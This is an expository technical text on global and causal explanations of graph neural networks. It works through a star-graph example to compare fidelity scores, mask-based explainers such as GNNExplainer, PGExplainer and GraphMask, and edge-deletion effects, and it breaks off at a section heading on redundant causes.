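# Global and causal explanations of graph neural networks

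## Graph neural networks and explanations of single predictions

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions from data made up of nodes and the links, or edges, between them. In a molecule, for example, the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges. Social networks, power grids and collections of papers that cite one another also have this form. A GNN computes each prediction through a long series of operations on learned numbers, and nobody can tell why it made the prediction just by looking at those numbers. Since about 2019, researchers have built methods that try to explain a GNN's predictions afterward. Most of them take one input and one prediction, and identify the parts of the input that mattered to that prediction.

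### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of a set of nodes $V$, a set of edges $E$ and, usually, a list of numerical features $x_v$ for each node $v$. If a node represents an atom, its features might encode the chemical element. In node classification, the model receives a graph in which some nodes are labeled and predicts the labels of the rest, such as the subject of each paper in a citation network. In graph classification, the model receives many separate graphs and predicts one label for each, such as whether a molecule causes mutations.

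Nearly all GNNs compute by message passing. Every node starts with its features as its state, $h_v^{(0)} = x_v$. In each round, every node gathers a message from each neighbour, combines the messages, and updates its own state with the result. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, writes one round with three functions, here without the optional features of edges:

$$m_v^{(l)} = \text{AGGREGATE}\big(\{\text{MSG}(h_u^{(l)}, h_v^{(l)}) : u \in N(v)\}\big)$$

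$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \text{UPDATE}\big(h_v^{(l)},\, m_v^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, and $l$ counts the rounds. All nodes share the same three functions, so one trained model can run on a graph of any size. A node's neighbours have no particular order, so AGGREGATE must give the same result for any ordering. It is usually a sum, a mean or a maximum. After $L$ rounds, a node's state depends on everything within $L$ steps of it and nothing further away.

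The last stage depends on the task. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement. For node classification, a small network turns each node's final state into a class. For graph classification, a step called readout first combines all the node states into one vector, again by a sum, mean or maximum, and the model then classifies that vector.

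Three architectures appear often in the literature on explanation. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds up the neighbours' states with equal weight. The graph convolutional network (GCN) scales each neighbour's contribution according to how many edges the two linked nodes have. The graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

### The star example

Take a graph with one central node, the hub, joined to eight leaves. Five leaves are blue and three are red. Each blue leaf sends the message +1 to the hub and each red leaf sends −1. The hub adds up what it receives, and the model outputs "positive" if the sum is above 0 and "negative" otherwise. With $b$ blue leaves and $r$ red ones the sum is

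$$s = b - r = 5 - 3 = 2,$$

so the output is "positive". There is one round of message passing, AGGREGATE is a sum, and the readout simply takes the hub's value.

The star also shows why the choice of aggregator matters. Bahi points out that a mean discards the number of neighbours and a maximum discards everything except the largest message. The star's mean is 2/8, or 0.25, and a star with ten blue and six red leaves has the same mean, although its sum is 4 rather than 2. The mean would still give the right label, since it has the same sign as the sum, but the maximum would not always do so. It equals +1 whenever any leaf is blue, so a star with one blue leaf and seven red ones would be labelled "positive".

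This model's rule fits in one line, so we can understand the model without an explanation method. That makes it useful for testing such methods, because we can check by hand whether an explanation matches what the model does.

### Scoring the parts of one input

An instance-level explanation accounts for one prediction on one input. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) represents it as a subgraph containing the parts of the input most relevant to the prediction. The paper contrasts this with a model-level explanation, which is meant to capture patterns that the model has learned over a whole data set. In practice, a method scores every edge or node, someone picks a threshold, and the edges or nodes that score above it form the explanatory subgraph.

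A survey by Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, sorts the instance-level methods into four families.

Gradient methods score an edge by how fast the output changes as the edge's weight changes. In the star, give each edge a weight of 1 that multiplies its message. The derivative of the sum is then +1 for a blue edge and −1 for a red one. Sensitivity analysis, one of the oldest methods, squares the derivative, so all eight edges get a score of 1 and the scores no longer distinguish blue from red. If one differentiates the label instead of the sum, every score is 0, because a tiny change to a sum of 2 doesn't change the label. Yuan and colleagues describe the same problem in trained networks, which they call saturation. Where the output is nearly flat, gradients give little information about what contributed to it.

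Decomposition methods pass the output score back layer by layer, dividing it among all parts of the input so that the shares add up to the original score. For the star, the sum of 2 splits into five shares of +1 and three of −1.

Perturbation methods alter or hide parts of the input and record how the output changes. Many use a mask, which is a set of weights on edges or nodes. *GNNExplainer* (2019), the best-known example, finds weights between 0 and 1 by optimisation.

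Surrogate methods sample many variants of the input, record the model's output on each, and fit a simple, readable model to these outputs. If one deleted random subsets of the star's eight edges and fitted a linear regression to the resulting sums, the regression would recover the coefficients +1 and −1 exactly. If it were fitted to the labels alone, it would recover them less precisely.

*A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) adds a fifth family, methods that generate the explanatory graph. It also separates factual methods, which look for the parts of the input that most influence the prediction, from counterfactual methods, which look for the smallest change to the input that would change the prediction. On the star, painting a single blue leaf red is one such change, because the sum becomes 4 − 4 = 0 and the output turns "negative".

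The families of methods nearly agree on the star graph because the sum is linear in the edge weights. A trained network with several layers isn't linear, so two methods can rank the same edges quite differently. The user must then decide which ranking to trust, usually without a correct answer to check it against.

### The two fidelity scores

The common way out is to test an explanation on the model itself. One removes part of the graph, runs the model again and compares the outputs. Write $f(G)$ for the model's score for the class it originally predicted on graph $G$, and $G_S$ for the explanatory subgraph. The two basic scores are

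$$\text{Fid}^{+} = f(G) - f(G \setminus G_S), \qquad \text{Fid}^{-} = f(G) - f(G_S).$$

Fid⁺ measures how much the prediction score drops when one deletes the explanatory subgraph. A high value means that the subgraph was necessary for the prediction. Fid⁻ measures how much the score drops when one keeps only the subgraph, and a low value means that the subgraph was sufficient. Yuan and colleagues average both over many graphs and give two versions of each. In one, $f$ is the predicted probability of the class. In the other, $f$ is 1 if the predicted label stays the same and 0 if it changes.

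Suppose a method explains the prediction for the star by a single blue edge. With only that edge, the hub receives +1 and the output is still "positive", so the edge is sufficient for the prediction. Measured on the label, Fid⁻ is 1 − 1 = 0, its best possible value. Without that edge, the hub receives 4 − 3 = 1 from the other seven and the output is again "positive". The edge is therefore unnecessary, and Fid⁺ is also 1 − 1 = 0, which is its worst possible value.

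The same arithmetic works for other explanations of the star:

| Explanation | Sum if kept alone | Sum if deleted | Fid⁻ (label) | Fid⁺ (label) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blue edge | 1, positive | 1, positive | 0 | 0 |
| Two blue edges | 2, positive | 0, negative | 0 | 1 |
| All five blue edges | 5, positive | −3, negative | 0 | 1 |
| One red edge | −1, negative | 3, positive | 1 | 0 |

All ten pairs of blue edges get perfect marks on both scores. None of these pairs contains a red leaf, although the red leaves are half of what the model compares.

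The scores also depend on the choice of $f$. If $f$ is the hub's sum instead of the label, the single blue edge scores 2 − 1 = 1 on both measures, because deleting it halves the sum, and so does deleting everything else. For all five blue edges, Fid⁻ is 2 − 5 = −3, because removing the red leaves raises the sum from 2 to 5. If the sign is kept, this is better than merely preserving the prediction. But *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) takes the absolute difference, so the value becomes 3 and counts against the explanation.

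The names are also inconsistent. That paper and *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) call Fid⁺ "necessity" and Fid⁻ "sufficiency", as above. Proszewska and Siddharth give "sufficiency" as another name for Fidelity+. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) swaps the formulas themselves, using the plus sign for the score for keeping the subgraph. Comparing fidelity figures from two papers therefore requires checking their formulas first.

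A third quantity, sparsity, is the fraction of the input that the explanation leaves out. In the star, it is 7/8 for an explanation that keeps one edge and 6/8 for one that keeps two. Sparsity is needed because an explanation that keeps the whole graph has a perfect Fid⁻ but explains nothing. Yuan and colleagues recommend comparing the fidelity of two methods only at equal sparsity.

### The usual test data

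Researchers often test explanation methods on artificial graphs that contain a planted motif, a small recurring pattern of nodes and edges. The most common motif is the "house", five nodes that form a square with a triangle on top.

*GNNExplainer* introduced a data set called BA-Shapes for node classification. Its base is a random graph of 300 nodes generated by the Barabási–Albert procedure, in which new nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many links. Eighty houses are attached to this graph at random places, and some random edges are added as noise. The model has to classify each node as part of the base graph or as the top, middle or bottom of a house.

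For graph classification, *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020) introduced BA-2Motifs, a set of 800 graphs. Half contain a house motif and half contain a ring of five nodes, and the label indicates which. The nodes have no informative features in either data set, so a model can succeed only by using the graph structure.

Planted motifs are attractive because they give explanations a known answer to be checked against. If the label depends on the house, a good explanation should presumably pick out the house. Yuan and colleagues treat the motif as only an approximate answer, since a trained model may have learned something other than the rule used to generate its data. In BA-2Motifs, for example, a house is a ring of five nodes with one extra edge across it, so the two classes differ by a single edge. A model could label a graph "ring" because that edge is missing, and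 an explanation that only selects edges present in the graph cannot express this.

The standard real-world data set is MUTAG, a collection of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. Chemists have linked this effect to carbon rings and nitro groups (NO₂), so researchers check whether explanations pick out these structures. The graphs are small, and *GNNInterpreter* (2022) reports an average of about 18 atoms and 20 bonds. *GNNExplainer* describes its MUTAG as 4,337 molecules, but Di Mauro and colleagues list MUTAG and Mutagenicity as separate data sets, so two papers that report results on MUTAG may have used different molecules.

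Yuan and colleagues compared explanations that kept 30% of the input on BA-2Motifs. Deleting the subgraph found by SubgraphX, a method that searches through candidate subgraphs, lowered the predicted probability by 0.86 on average. For GNNExplainer the drop was 0.50, barely more than the 0.49 from deleting a random selection of the same size. On BA-Shapes GNNExplainer did clearly better than random deletion, at 0.29 against 0.19. A fidelity score means little without such a baseline, perhaps because graphs with pieces cut out are unlike the graphs the model was trained on.

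### Interventions and structural causal models

Deleting an edge and rerunning the model is a small experiment. In causal language, its central step is an intervention, which means setting a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it, and observing what follows.

Suppose that people open umbrellas when it rains, and that the pavement gets wet when it rains or when someone turns on a hose. Open umbrellas are then good evidence of a wet pavement. But if someone persuades everybody to open umbrellas on a dry day, the pavement stays dry, while turning on the hose wets it. Observation shows that open umbrellas and wet pavements occur together, but only an intervention shows that umbrellas have no effect on the pavement.

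A structural causal model writes such a situation down exactly. It lists the variables and gives, for each variable that has causes in the list, a function that says how those causes produce it. The example has four variables, rain, hose, umbrellas and pavement, and two functions:

- umbrellas are open if there is rain;
- the pavement is wet if there is rain or the hose is on.

Rain and the hose get their values from outside the model. To intervene on the umbrellas, we replace their function with the constant "open" and leave the rest of the model as it is. The function for the pavement doesn't depend on the umbrellas, so the pavement doesn't change.

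A trained GNN fits this scheme unusually well. In the star, the variables are the leaves' colours, the edges, the messages, the hub's sum and the output, and the functions are the model's own computation. One may have to guess the functions for pavements, but those of a GNN are all on the computer, so anyone with access to the model can intervene and read off the result. Setting one blue leaf to red changes the output to "negative". Deleting that leaf's edge instead leaves the output "positive", because the sum falls only to 1. The results differ because the first intervention tests the effect of the leaf's colour and the second tests the effect of its edge.

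All this concerns the model. Whether a nitro group makes a molecule mutagenic is a question about chemistry, which has its own causal model with unknown functions. Di Mauro and colleagues make the same distinction when they warn that a large effect of deletion does not by itself establish a cause in the process that produced the data.

### What a list of scored edges leaves open

Even the best possible list of scores for the star, +1 for each blue edge and −1 for each red one, does not determine what the model does in general. A second model could compute the same sum but output "positive" only above 1.5. It would give the same output and the same scores on this star, but the opposite output on a star with four blue leaves and three red ones. To tell the two models apart, one has to look at more than one input, which most of the field has not done. Proszewska and Siddharth tabulate the evaluations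 in 19 earlier works, only three of which evaluated explanations at the level of the model. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025) still describes the behaviour of models over whole classes as "largely unexplored".

A list with one number per edge also doesn't fully describe what causes the output. Deleting any single edge of the star leaves the label unchanged, but deleting any two of the five blue edges flips it. The list can't represent this condition, and it doesn't specify whether each number refers to deleting an edge, recolouring a leaf or something else.

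It is also unclear whether the scores measure causes. A derivative describes the effect of an infinitely small change to the input, but no real change to a molecule is that small. The coefficients of a surrogate describe a simpler model, and they depend on which variants of the input were sampled to fit it. A learned mask can give an edge a weight of 0.7, although an edge in the data is either present or absent.

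## What a learned mask score measures

A weight of 0.7 on an edge is the solution to an optimisation problem, and interpreting it requires knowing that problem. GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GraphMask all learn masks, but each solves a different problem, so their scores can differ for the same model and input even when all three work as intended.

### GNNExplainer

GNNExplainer takes one prediction of a trained model and looks for a small subgraph that leaves the model as certain as possible. *GNNExplainer* states the goal in terms of mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

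$$\max_{G_S}\; MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S)$$

Here $Y$ is the predicted class and $H$ is entropy, which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. The model is fixed, so $H(Y)$ is a constant, and the task reduces to making the second entropy small. (The method can also learn a mask on node features, which the star doesn't need.)

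Most graphs have too many subgraphs to try them all. The star's eight edges give $2^8 = 256$ subgraphs, and a molecule with 20 bonds has about a million. GNNExplainer therefore gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to lower the loss. In theory, each weight is the probability that the edge is present, and the method should sample many subgraphs and average their losses. Instead, it runs the model once per step on the average graph, in which an edge with probability 0.6 carries 0.6 of its message. The paper justifies this shortcut with an inequality that assumes a convex loss. It acknowledges that a neural network's loss isn't convex, but reports that the explanations were often good anyway.

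Entropy causes a second problem, because it is low whenever the model is confident, whichever class it is confident about. To see this on the star, turn the hub's sum $s$ into a probability of "positive" with the sigmoid function, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The full star gets $\sigma(2) = 0.88$. The three red edges alone get $\sigma(-3) = 0.05$, a confident "negative". That has lower entropy than the full star, but it hardly explains why the model answered "positive". The loss that GNNExplainer minimises in practice avoids this by naming the class:

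$$\min_M\; -\log P\big(Y = \hat{y} \mid G = A \odot \sigma(M)\big)$$

The matrix $A$ records which nodes are linked, and $M$ holds one adjustable number per edge. The sigmoid maps each number in $M$ to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the result by $A$ entry by entry. The loss is small when the model, given the masked graph, assigns a high probability to $\hat{y}$, the class it originally predicted.

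This loss alone does not penalise keeping a harmless edge, so GNNExplainer adds two penalties. One is the sum of all the weights times a coefficient, which the paper sets to 0.005. The other is the entropy of each weight, which is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so it pushes weights towards 0 or 1. After 100 to 300 rounds of optimisation, GNNExplainer removes edges with weights below a threshold, and the remaining edges form the explanatory subgraph. In the paper's experiments, the threshold was the highest one that left a subgraph of at least a preset size. On the artificial graphs, this was the size of the planted motif, so the method received part of the right answer in advance.

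### The best mask for the star

The star is simple enough to solve exactly. Let $B$ be the total weight on the five blue edges and $R$ the total weight on the three red ones, so that the masked sum is $s = B - R$. With a size coefficient of 0.05 and no entropy penalty, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma(B - R) + 0.05\,(B + R).$$

Raising a red weight slightly changes the loss at the rate $\sigma(-s) + 0.05$. This is always above zero, so every red weight goes to 0. For a blue weight the rate is $-\sigma(-s) + 0.05$, which is negative as long as $\sigma(-s)$ exceeds 0.05. The blue weights therefore grow until $\sigma(-s) = 0.05$, which happens at

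$$s = \ln 19 \approx 2.94.$$

At the optimum, the red edges have weight 0 and the blue edges' weights add up to 2.94. The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 on the masked star, compared with 0.88 on the original. The mask increases the model's confidence in the prediction it is meant to explain because nothing in the loss discourages exceeding the original probability.

The number 2.94 comes from the penalty. For any coefficient $\lambda$ the blue weights grow until $\sigma(-s) = \lambda$, or until all five of them reach 1:

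| Size coefficient | Total blue weight | Total red weight | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5 (the maximum) | 0 | 0.993 |
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Below the maximum, the probability is $1 - \lambda$. The choice of $\lambda$ therefore sets how confident the masked model will be, and that confidence determines the total weight. The total weight would also be 2.94 for a star with five blue leaves and no red ones.

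The loss determines the total weight of the five blue edges but not how it is divided among them. All five can have a weight of 0.59, or two can have 1, a third 0.94 and the others 0. These masks have exactly the same loss, as do infinitely many others. Which one gradient descent reaches depends on the starting weights, which are usually random. A user who sees the second mask may conclude that three of the blue leaves mattered and two didn't, although the model treats all five alike. A strong entropy penalty would remove the fractional weights but not the ambiguity, because any three of the five blue edges make an equally good whole-edge mask, and there are ten ways to choose them. Each of these ten masks has a loss of 0.1986, compared with 0.1985 for the fractional optimum.

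The zeros on the red edges are more misleading. Deleting a red edge shifts the sum by 1, as much as deleting a blue one. Yet the red edges get the lowest possible score, because they count against the prediction and the mask does better without them. Suppose the star had a ninth leaf, a grey one that sent a message of 0. Its edge would add to the penalty without changing the sum, so its weight would also go to 0. The scores alone wouldn't distinguish the three red leaves, which almost reversed the prediction, from the grey leaf, which the model ignores.

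Finally, the optimal mask uses fractional edges, which never occur in the data. A leaf sends +1 or −1, never 0.59. A fractional message is harmless in this model because the hub only adds, but a trained network with several layers has been trained only on whole edges, and its response to 0.59 of one could be anything. The weights also work poorly as probabilities. If one keeps each blue edge with probability 0.59 and averages over the resulting subgraphs, the first term of the loss is 0.087, compared with 0.051 on the average graph, which is the only graph the optimisation used.

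### One generator for all inputs

GNNExplainer has to solve a new optimisation problem for each prediction. PGExplainer, the method of *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, trains a single small network, the generator, that produces masks for all inputs. The generator reads the final states $z_i$ and $z_j$ that the GNN has computed for the two ends of an edge, and outputs a number for that edge:

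$$\omega_{ij} = \text{MLP}([z_i; z_j])$$

MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, an ordinary neural network. The brackets join the two states into one list. For node classification, the generator also takes as input the state of the node whose prediction is being explained, since an edge can matter for one node's prediction but not another's.

During training, PGExplainer turns $\omega_{ij}$ into a random weight between 0 and 1, runs the GNN on the masked graph, and adjusts the generator so that the masked predictions match the original ones over the whole training set. A temperature setting controls how close the random weights come to 0 or 1. Fairly high temperatures worked well in the paper's experiments, which lowered the temperature from 5 to 2 as training progressed. At a temperature of 2, an edge whose $\omega$ corresponds to a 95% chance of being present typically has a weight of about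 0.81, so this method also relies on fractional edges.

PGExplainer's loss compares the masked prediction with all the original probabilities, not only with the winning class as GNNExplainer's does, so it also penalizes a masked prediction that is more confident than the original. In the star calculation, with the same penalty of 0.05 per unit of weight, this moves the optimum to $\sigma(s) = 0.88 - 0.05 = 0.83$. The total blue weight is then 1.59 instead of 2.94, and the prediction for the masked star is slightly less confident than for the real one. The red weights are still 0. However, the shared generator does determine how the total is divided. All five blue edges join the same hub to leaves in the same state, so the generator receives the same input for each edge and must give each the same score, here 0.32.

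The paper tested PGExplainer using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen edge from a planted motif scores higher than a randomly chosen other edge. In graph classification, its AUC was up to 24.7% higher than that of the best earlier method. It also explained new inputs up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer, because it needs no new optimisation.

The paper also claims that the shared generator provides "model-level explanations for each instance with a global view of the GNN model". The generator has learned from many inputs, but it gives the user a separate mask for each graph. Any general rule would be in the generator's weights, and the generator is a neural network with a hidden layer of 64 units, which would itself need explaining.

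Even a user who studied all the masks could miss the rule. Suppose the generator gives high scores to blue edges and low scores to red ones on every "positive" star. That pattern fits our model, which compares the two colours. It also fits a model that ignores red and predicts "positive" whenever there are at least three blue leaves, because ignored edges and opposing edges both score near 0. A global explanation would have to distinguish these two models, which classify a star with three blue leaves and four red ones differently.

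To explain a whole class, GNNExplainer proposes picking a typical node of the class, aligning other nodes' explanations with that node's explanation, and taking the median of the aligned masks as a prototype. The paper tests this with ten explanations per class and describes the alignment as hard in practice. The prototype summarises what the masks have in common, so if every mask omits the red edges, the prototype does too.

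### GraphMask

Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, developed GraphMask for models that process language. It asks which messages a model could do without, and it asks separately for each layer, because an edge may carry something useful in the first round of message passing and nothing in the second. Each message $m_{u,v}^{(k)}$ from node $u$ to node $v$ in layer $k$ gets a gate $z_{u,v}^{(k)}$ that is either open (1) or closed (0):

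$$\tilde{m}_{u,v}^{(k)} = z_{u,v}^{(k)}\, m_{u,v}^{(k)} + \big(1 - z_{u,v}^{(k)}\big)\, b^{(k)}$$

When the gate is closed, GraphMask replaces the original message with $b^{(k)}$, a learned message shared by all edges in a layer. Schlichtkrull and colleagues chose replacement over deletion because a model trained on nodes with many neighbours can become unstable when a node has few. Some edges carry no useful information but are still needed to keep the number of messages normal.

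GraphMask also drops the price per edge. It minimises the number of open gates under a limit on how far the output may move:

$$\min\; \sum_{k}\sum_{(u,v)} \mathbf{1}\big[z_{u,v}^{(k)} \neq 0\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D\big[f(G)\,\|\,f(G_S)\big] \leq \beta$$

$D$ measures the difference between the original output and the masked one, and $\beta$ is the tolerance, 0.03 in the paper's experiments. The user still has to choose $\beta$, but a tolerance on the output is easier to interpret than a penalty on edge weight. Gradient descent can't work with strict on-off gates, so training uses random gates that have some probability of being exactly 0 or exactly 1 and otherwise lie in between. In the experiments, nearly all the gates ended up close to 0 or 1.

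As in PGExplainer, one small network serves all inputs. It sets each gate from the states of the two nodes and the message between them at that layer. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this sharing "amortisation", and they use it both for speed and to avoid what they call hindsight bias. A method that optimises a mask for one prediction is given that prediction in advance, so it can find the smallest set of edges that produces it, whether or not the model used those edges. On the star, for example, a single blue edge is enough for "positive", but the model used more than one edge to reach its answer.

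A shared gate network without access to the answer can't do this. Closing all red gates would do no harm on stars where blue wins, but wherever red wins the masked model would output "positive" and break the limit. The gate for a red edge depends only on that edge and its two ends, before the hub has added anything up, so the network can't close it in one kind of star and open it in the other, and has to keep the red edges everywhere.

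PGExplainer's generator does not have this limitation because it takes the nodes' final states as input, and in the star the hub's final state is the sum itself. The generator could therefore learn to keep blue edges when the sum is positive and red edges when it is negative, so hindsight bias can return despite the sharing.

### A test with a known answer

Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested their argument on a task very close to our example. Each graph was a star with 6 to 12 leaves, and each edge had one of several colours. A query named two colours, and a one-layer GNN had to decide whether the star had more edges of the first colour than of the second. The model classified every example correctly. They reasoned that to do this, it must count all edges of both colours and ignore the rest. For stars with more edges of the first colour, their gold standard therefore kept every edge of the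 two colours and discarded all others.

The GraphMask paper compares the method with four others and with a version of itself that optimises the gates separately for each example. Among the four, erasure search looks for the largest set of edges that can be removed without changing the prediction. Integrated gradients adds up gradients as it scales the edges from full strength down to zero. The information bottleneck replaces parts of the messages with noise. Precision is the percentage of kept edges that belong to the gold standard, recall is the percentage of gold-standard edges that the method kept, and F1 combines the two.

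| Method | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphMask, shared gates | 99.4 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 90.8 | 88.3 | 93.5 |
| Information bottleneck | 52.6 | 55.3 | 51.5 |
| GraphMask, separate gates | 41.2 | 96.7 | 26.2 |
| GNNExplainer | 28.7 | 100.0 | 16.8 |
| Erasure search | 28.6 | 100.0 | 16.7 |

GNNExplainer did almost exactly as well as erasure search. Every edge it kept was relevant, but it kept only about a sixth of the edges the model used. The researchers examined the masks and found a single edge of the winning colour, as hindsight bias predicts. GraphMask with separate gates found the same solution. This suggests that sharing the gates caused the improvement, since the two versions of GraphMask are otherwise alike. Integrated gradients came second, but its scores varied so much with the number of edges that no single threshold worked for all the star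 graphs.

PGExplainer appeared at about the same time and wasn't part of the comparison. GNNExplainer also arguably has a different goal. If someone wants a smallest set of edges that suffices for the prediction, one edge is correct, and it is an error only by the gold standard. GraphMask's mask is nearly perfect, but it marks both colours as "kept", so a reader learns that the model uses them but not that they have opposite effects on the prediction.

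Hindsight bias also appeared in explanations of a trained language model that answers questions by linking mentions of people, places and things across several documents, using three layers of message passing. GraphMask kept 27% of the edges while reducing accuracy by 0.4%, and about half of the kept edges were in the bottom layer. When the gates were optimised separately for each example, only 0.4% of the kept edges were in the bottom layer and 91% were in the top one. GNNExplainer gave the bottom layer 4.3% of its total score. The researchers then removed whole layers to check these results. Accuracy fell by 26% without the bottom layer and by 7% without the top one, so the methods that optimise for one example at a time had given very little weight to the layer that mattered most for accuracy.

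This study also comes closer to a global statement than any single mask does, because it describes a regularity in the model's behavior over a whole data set. Edges of one type, which join all mentions that have no other connection, made up most of what GraphMask kept in the bottom layer, and GraphMask never kept them in higher layers. The researchers found this by sorting the edges by type and counting them, which was possible because the types were meaningful.

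### Masks and edge gradients

He, Rafiey, Mishne and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, asked whether GNNExplainer's optimisation finds anything that a simple gradient would miss. They used the gradient of the model's raw output with respect to each edge. In the star, that output is the hub's sum. They proved that, for a GNN with a single linear layer that sums messages and chooses between two classes, the mutual information is highest when the mask keeps exactly the edges that contribute positively to the predicted class. In the star, those are the five blue edges, which can be identified from the signs of the gradients without optimisation.

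Their second result covers deeper networks, but only for edges whose gradient never changes sign while the edge's weight goes from 0 to 1. The best weight for such an edge is 1 if the gradient is positive and 0 if it is negative, regardless of the gradient's size. A leaf that sent +3 would therefore get the same score as one that sent +1. He and colleagues suggest this may be why plain gradients sometimes beat GNNExplainer on real data.

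Neither result includes the penalties, which they analyse separately. The size penalty adds the same constant to the slope of the loss for every edge. The entropy penalty has no effect on average at the start, when the weights are random around 0.5, but then speeds up each weight's movement towards 0 or 1, depending on the direction of its first step. This explains why the star's blue weights stopped at a total of 2.94 when the gradient alone would have taken them to 5. With a coefficient of 0.05, the slope of the loss changes sign before the weights reach 1, so the condition fails once the penalty is included. With the coefficient of 0.001 that He and colleagues used in their first experiment, all five weights would reach 1.

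In that experiment, which also involved counting colours, a one-layer linear model learned to predict whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours in a graph of 2,000 nodes, nearly all grey. The researchers compared GNNExplainer's masks with a crude rule that scores an edge 1 if its gradient is above a tiny threshold and 0 otherwise. The average cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two masks are proportional, was 0.998. Opposing edges and irrelevant grey ones both scored zero, as in the star with the ninth leaf.

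They also found a simple remedy, which is to run GNNExplainer on the opposite class, so that it keeps the edges that count against the prediction. For our star, this gives the three red edges a total weight of 2.94, so each is close to 1, and the blue edges go to 0. When He and colleagues subtracted the opposite-class masks from the original ones, the result had a similarity of 0.974 with the raw gradients, signs included.

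The agreement is weaker for realistic models. On a task that required four layers, the similarity to the crude rule was 0.85. The researchers then trained networks with one to five layers on eight real data sets and checked how often the condition held by lowering each edge's weight from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05. Few gradients changed sign in node classification, but almost all did in graph classification, which includes the molecules of MUTAG. GNNExplainer's masks still resembled the crude rule there, and He and colleagues suggest that the direction of the sign changes may explain why, but their proof no longer applies. They acknowledge that the proof treats edges one at a time and so may miss edges that matter only in combination. They leave methods with a shared generator, such as PGExplainer, to future work.

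### What a mask score licenses

A mask can support the claim that certain edges are sufficient for the model's prediction on one input if, after the mask is cut at a threshold, the model is rerun on the remaining edges and predicts the same class. The rerun is needed because the optimisation may have tested only a graph with fractional edge weights. In the star, the mask with 0.59 on every blue edge leaves no edges at a threshold of 0.6. GraphMask supports a somewhat different claim, that the output stays within the tolerance when learned replacements are substituted for all the closed messages at once.

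A high score does not show that the prediction depends on the edge, since another run might have left that edge out. Repeating the optimisation from several starting points and with several penalties shows how much of a mask is accidental. In the star, the scores of individual blue edges would vary from run to run, while the red edges would stay at zero. Even stable zeros don't show that the red edges are irrelevant, and explaining the opposite class is a quick way to check whether they are. Measuring how much the output changes without a given edge is a separate step that requires deleting the edge.

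A mask also doesn't carry over to other inputs, even very similar ones. In *Probing GNN Explainers*, Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021) account for this when they measure faithfulness. They change a node's features slightly or rewire a few of its edges, apply the original mask to each altered version, and average the difference between the model's output with the mask and without it. For example, if the mask keeps three blue edges of the star and one of the other two blue leaves is painted red, the model's output changes to "negative", but the masked star still has a sum of 3 and is still classified as "positive". In tests on nine real-world data sets, they found that randomly chosen edges were about as faithful as the explanations of established methods, and sometimes more so.

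## The causal effect of an edge on a prediction

Deleting an edge and rerunning the model is an intervention on the structural causal model that the GNN itself forms. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, write this causal model, for a GNN with $L$ layers of message passing, as

$$E, X = f^{(0)}(U), \qquad H^{(k)} = f^{(k)}\big(E, H^{(k-1)}\big), \qquad Y = f^{(L+1)}\big(H^{(L)}\big)$$

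Here $E$ stands for the edges, $X$ for the node features, $H^{(k)}$ for all the node states after round $k$ (with $H^{(0)} = X$) and $Y$ for the output. $U$ is whatever produced the graph, and $f^{(0)}$ is the only unknown function. An intervention on the edges replaces the value of $E$ with a set of our choice and leaves $X$ unchanged. If we care only about inputs and outputs, we can substitute the layers into one another and write the whole model as $Y = f(E, X)$.

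The edges appear in the function for every round, so deleting an edge removes its messages from all rounds at once, and the result is the edge's total effect. GraphMask, by contrast, has separate gates for each layer, so it can close an edge in one layer and leave it open in another.

### Deleting one edge or several

The effect of deleting an edge $e$, and the joint effect of deleting a set of edges $S$, are

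$$\Delta(e) = f(G) - f(G \setminus e), \qquad \Delta(S) = f(G) - f(G \setminus S).$$

If $S$ is an explanatory subgraph, $\Delta(S)$ is simply its Fid⁺ on one graph. As with fidelity, $f$ can be the star's sum, the probability of "positive" or the label, and the effects differ accordingly:

| Deleted from the star | Effect on the sum | Effect on the probability | Effect on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
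| One blue edge | 1 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Two blue edges | 2 | 0.38 | 1 |
| One red edge | −1 | −0.07 | 0 |

The effects on the sum are additive, so the single-edge effects tell us everything about larger deletions. For the label they tell us nothing, because all eight of them are zero. The gap between a joint effect and the total of the single effects is the interaction:

$$I(S) = \Delta(S) - \sum_{e \in S} \Delta(e)$$

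For two blue edges, it is 0 when measured on the sum, 0.08 on the probability and 1 on the label. So whether two edges "work together" depends partly on which output we measure.

An edge's effect also depends on the architecture. If the hub took the mean of its messages, deleting a blue edge would lower the mean from 2/8 to 1/7, an effect of 0.11, while deleting a red one would raise it to 3/7, an effect of −0.18. The red edge now has the effect that is larger in magnitude, although its message is no stronger, because deleting an edge also changes the number the hub divides by.

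### Redundant causes

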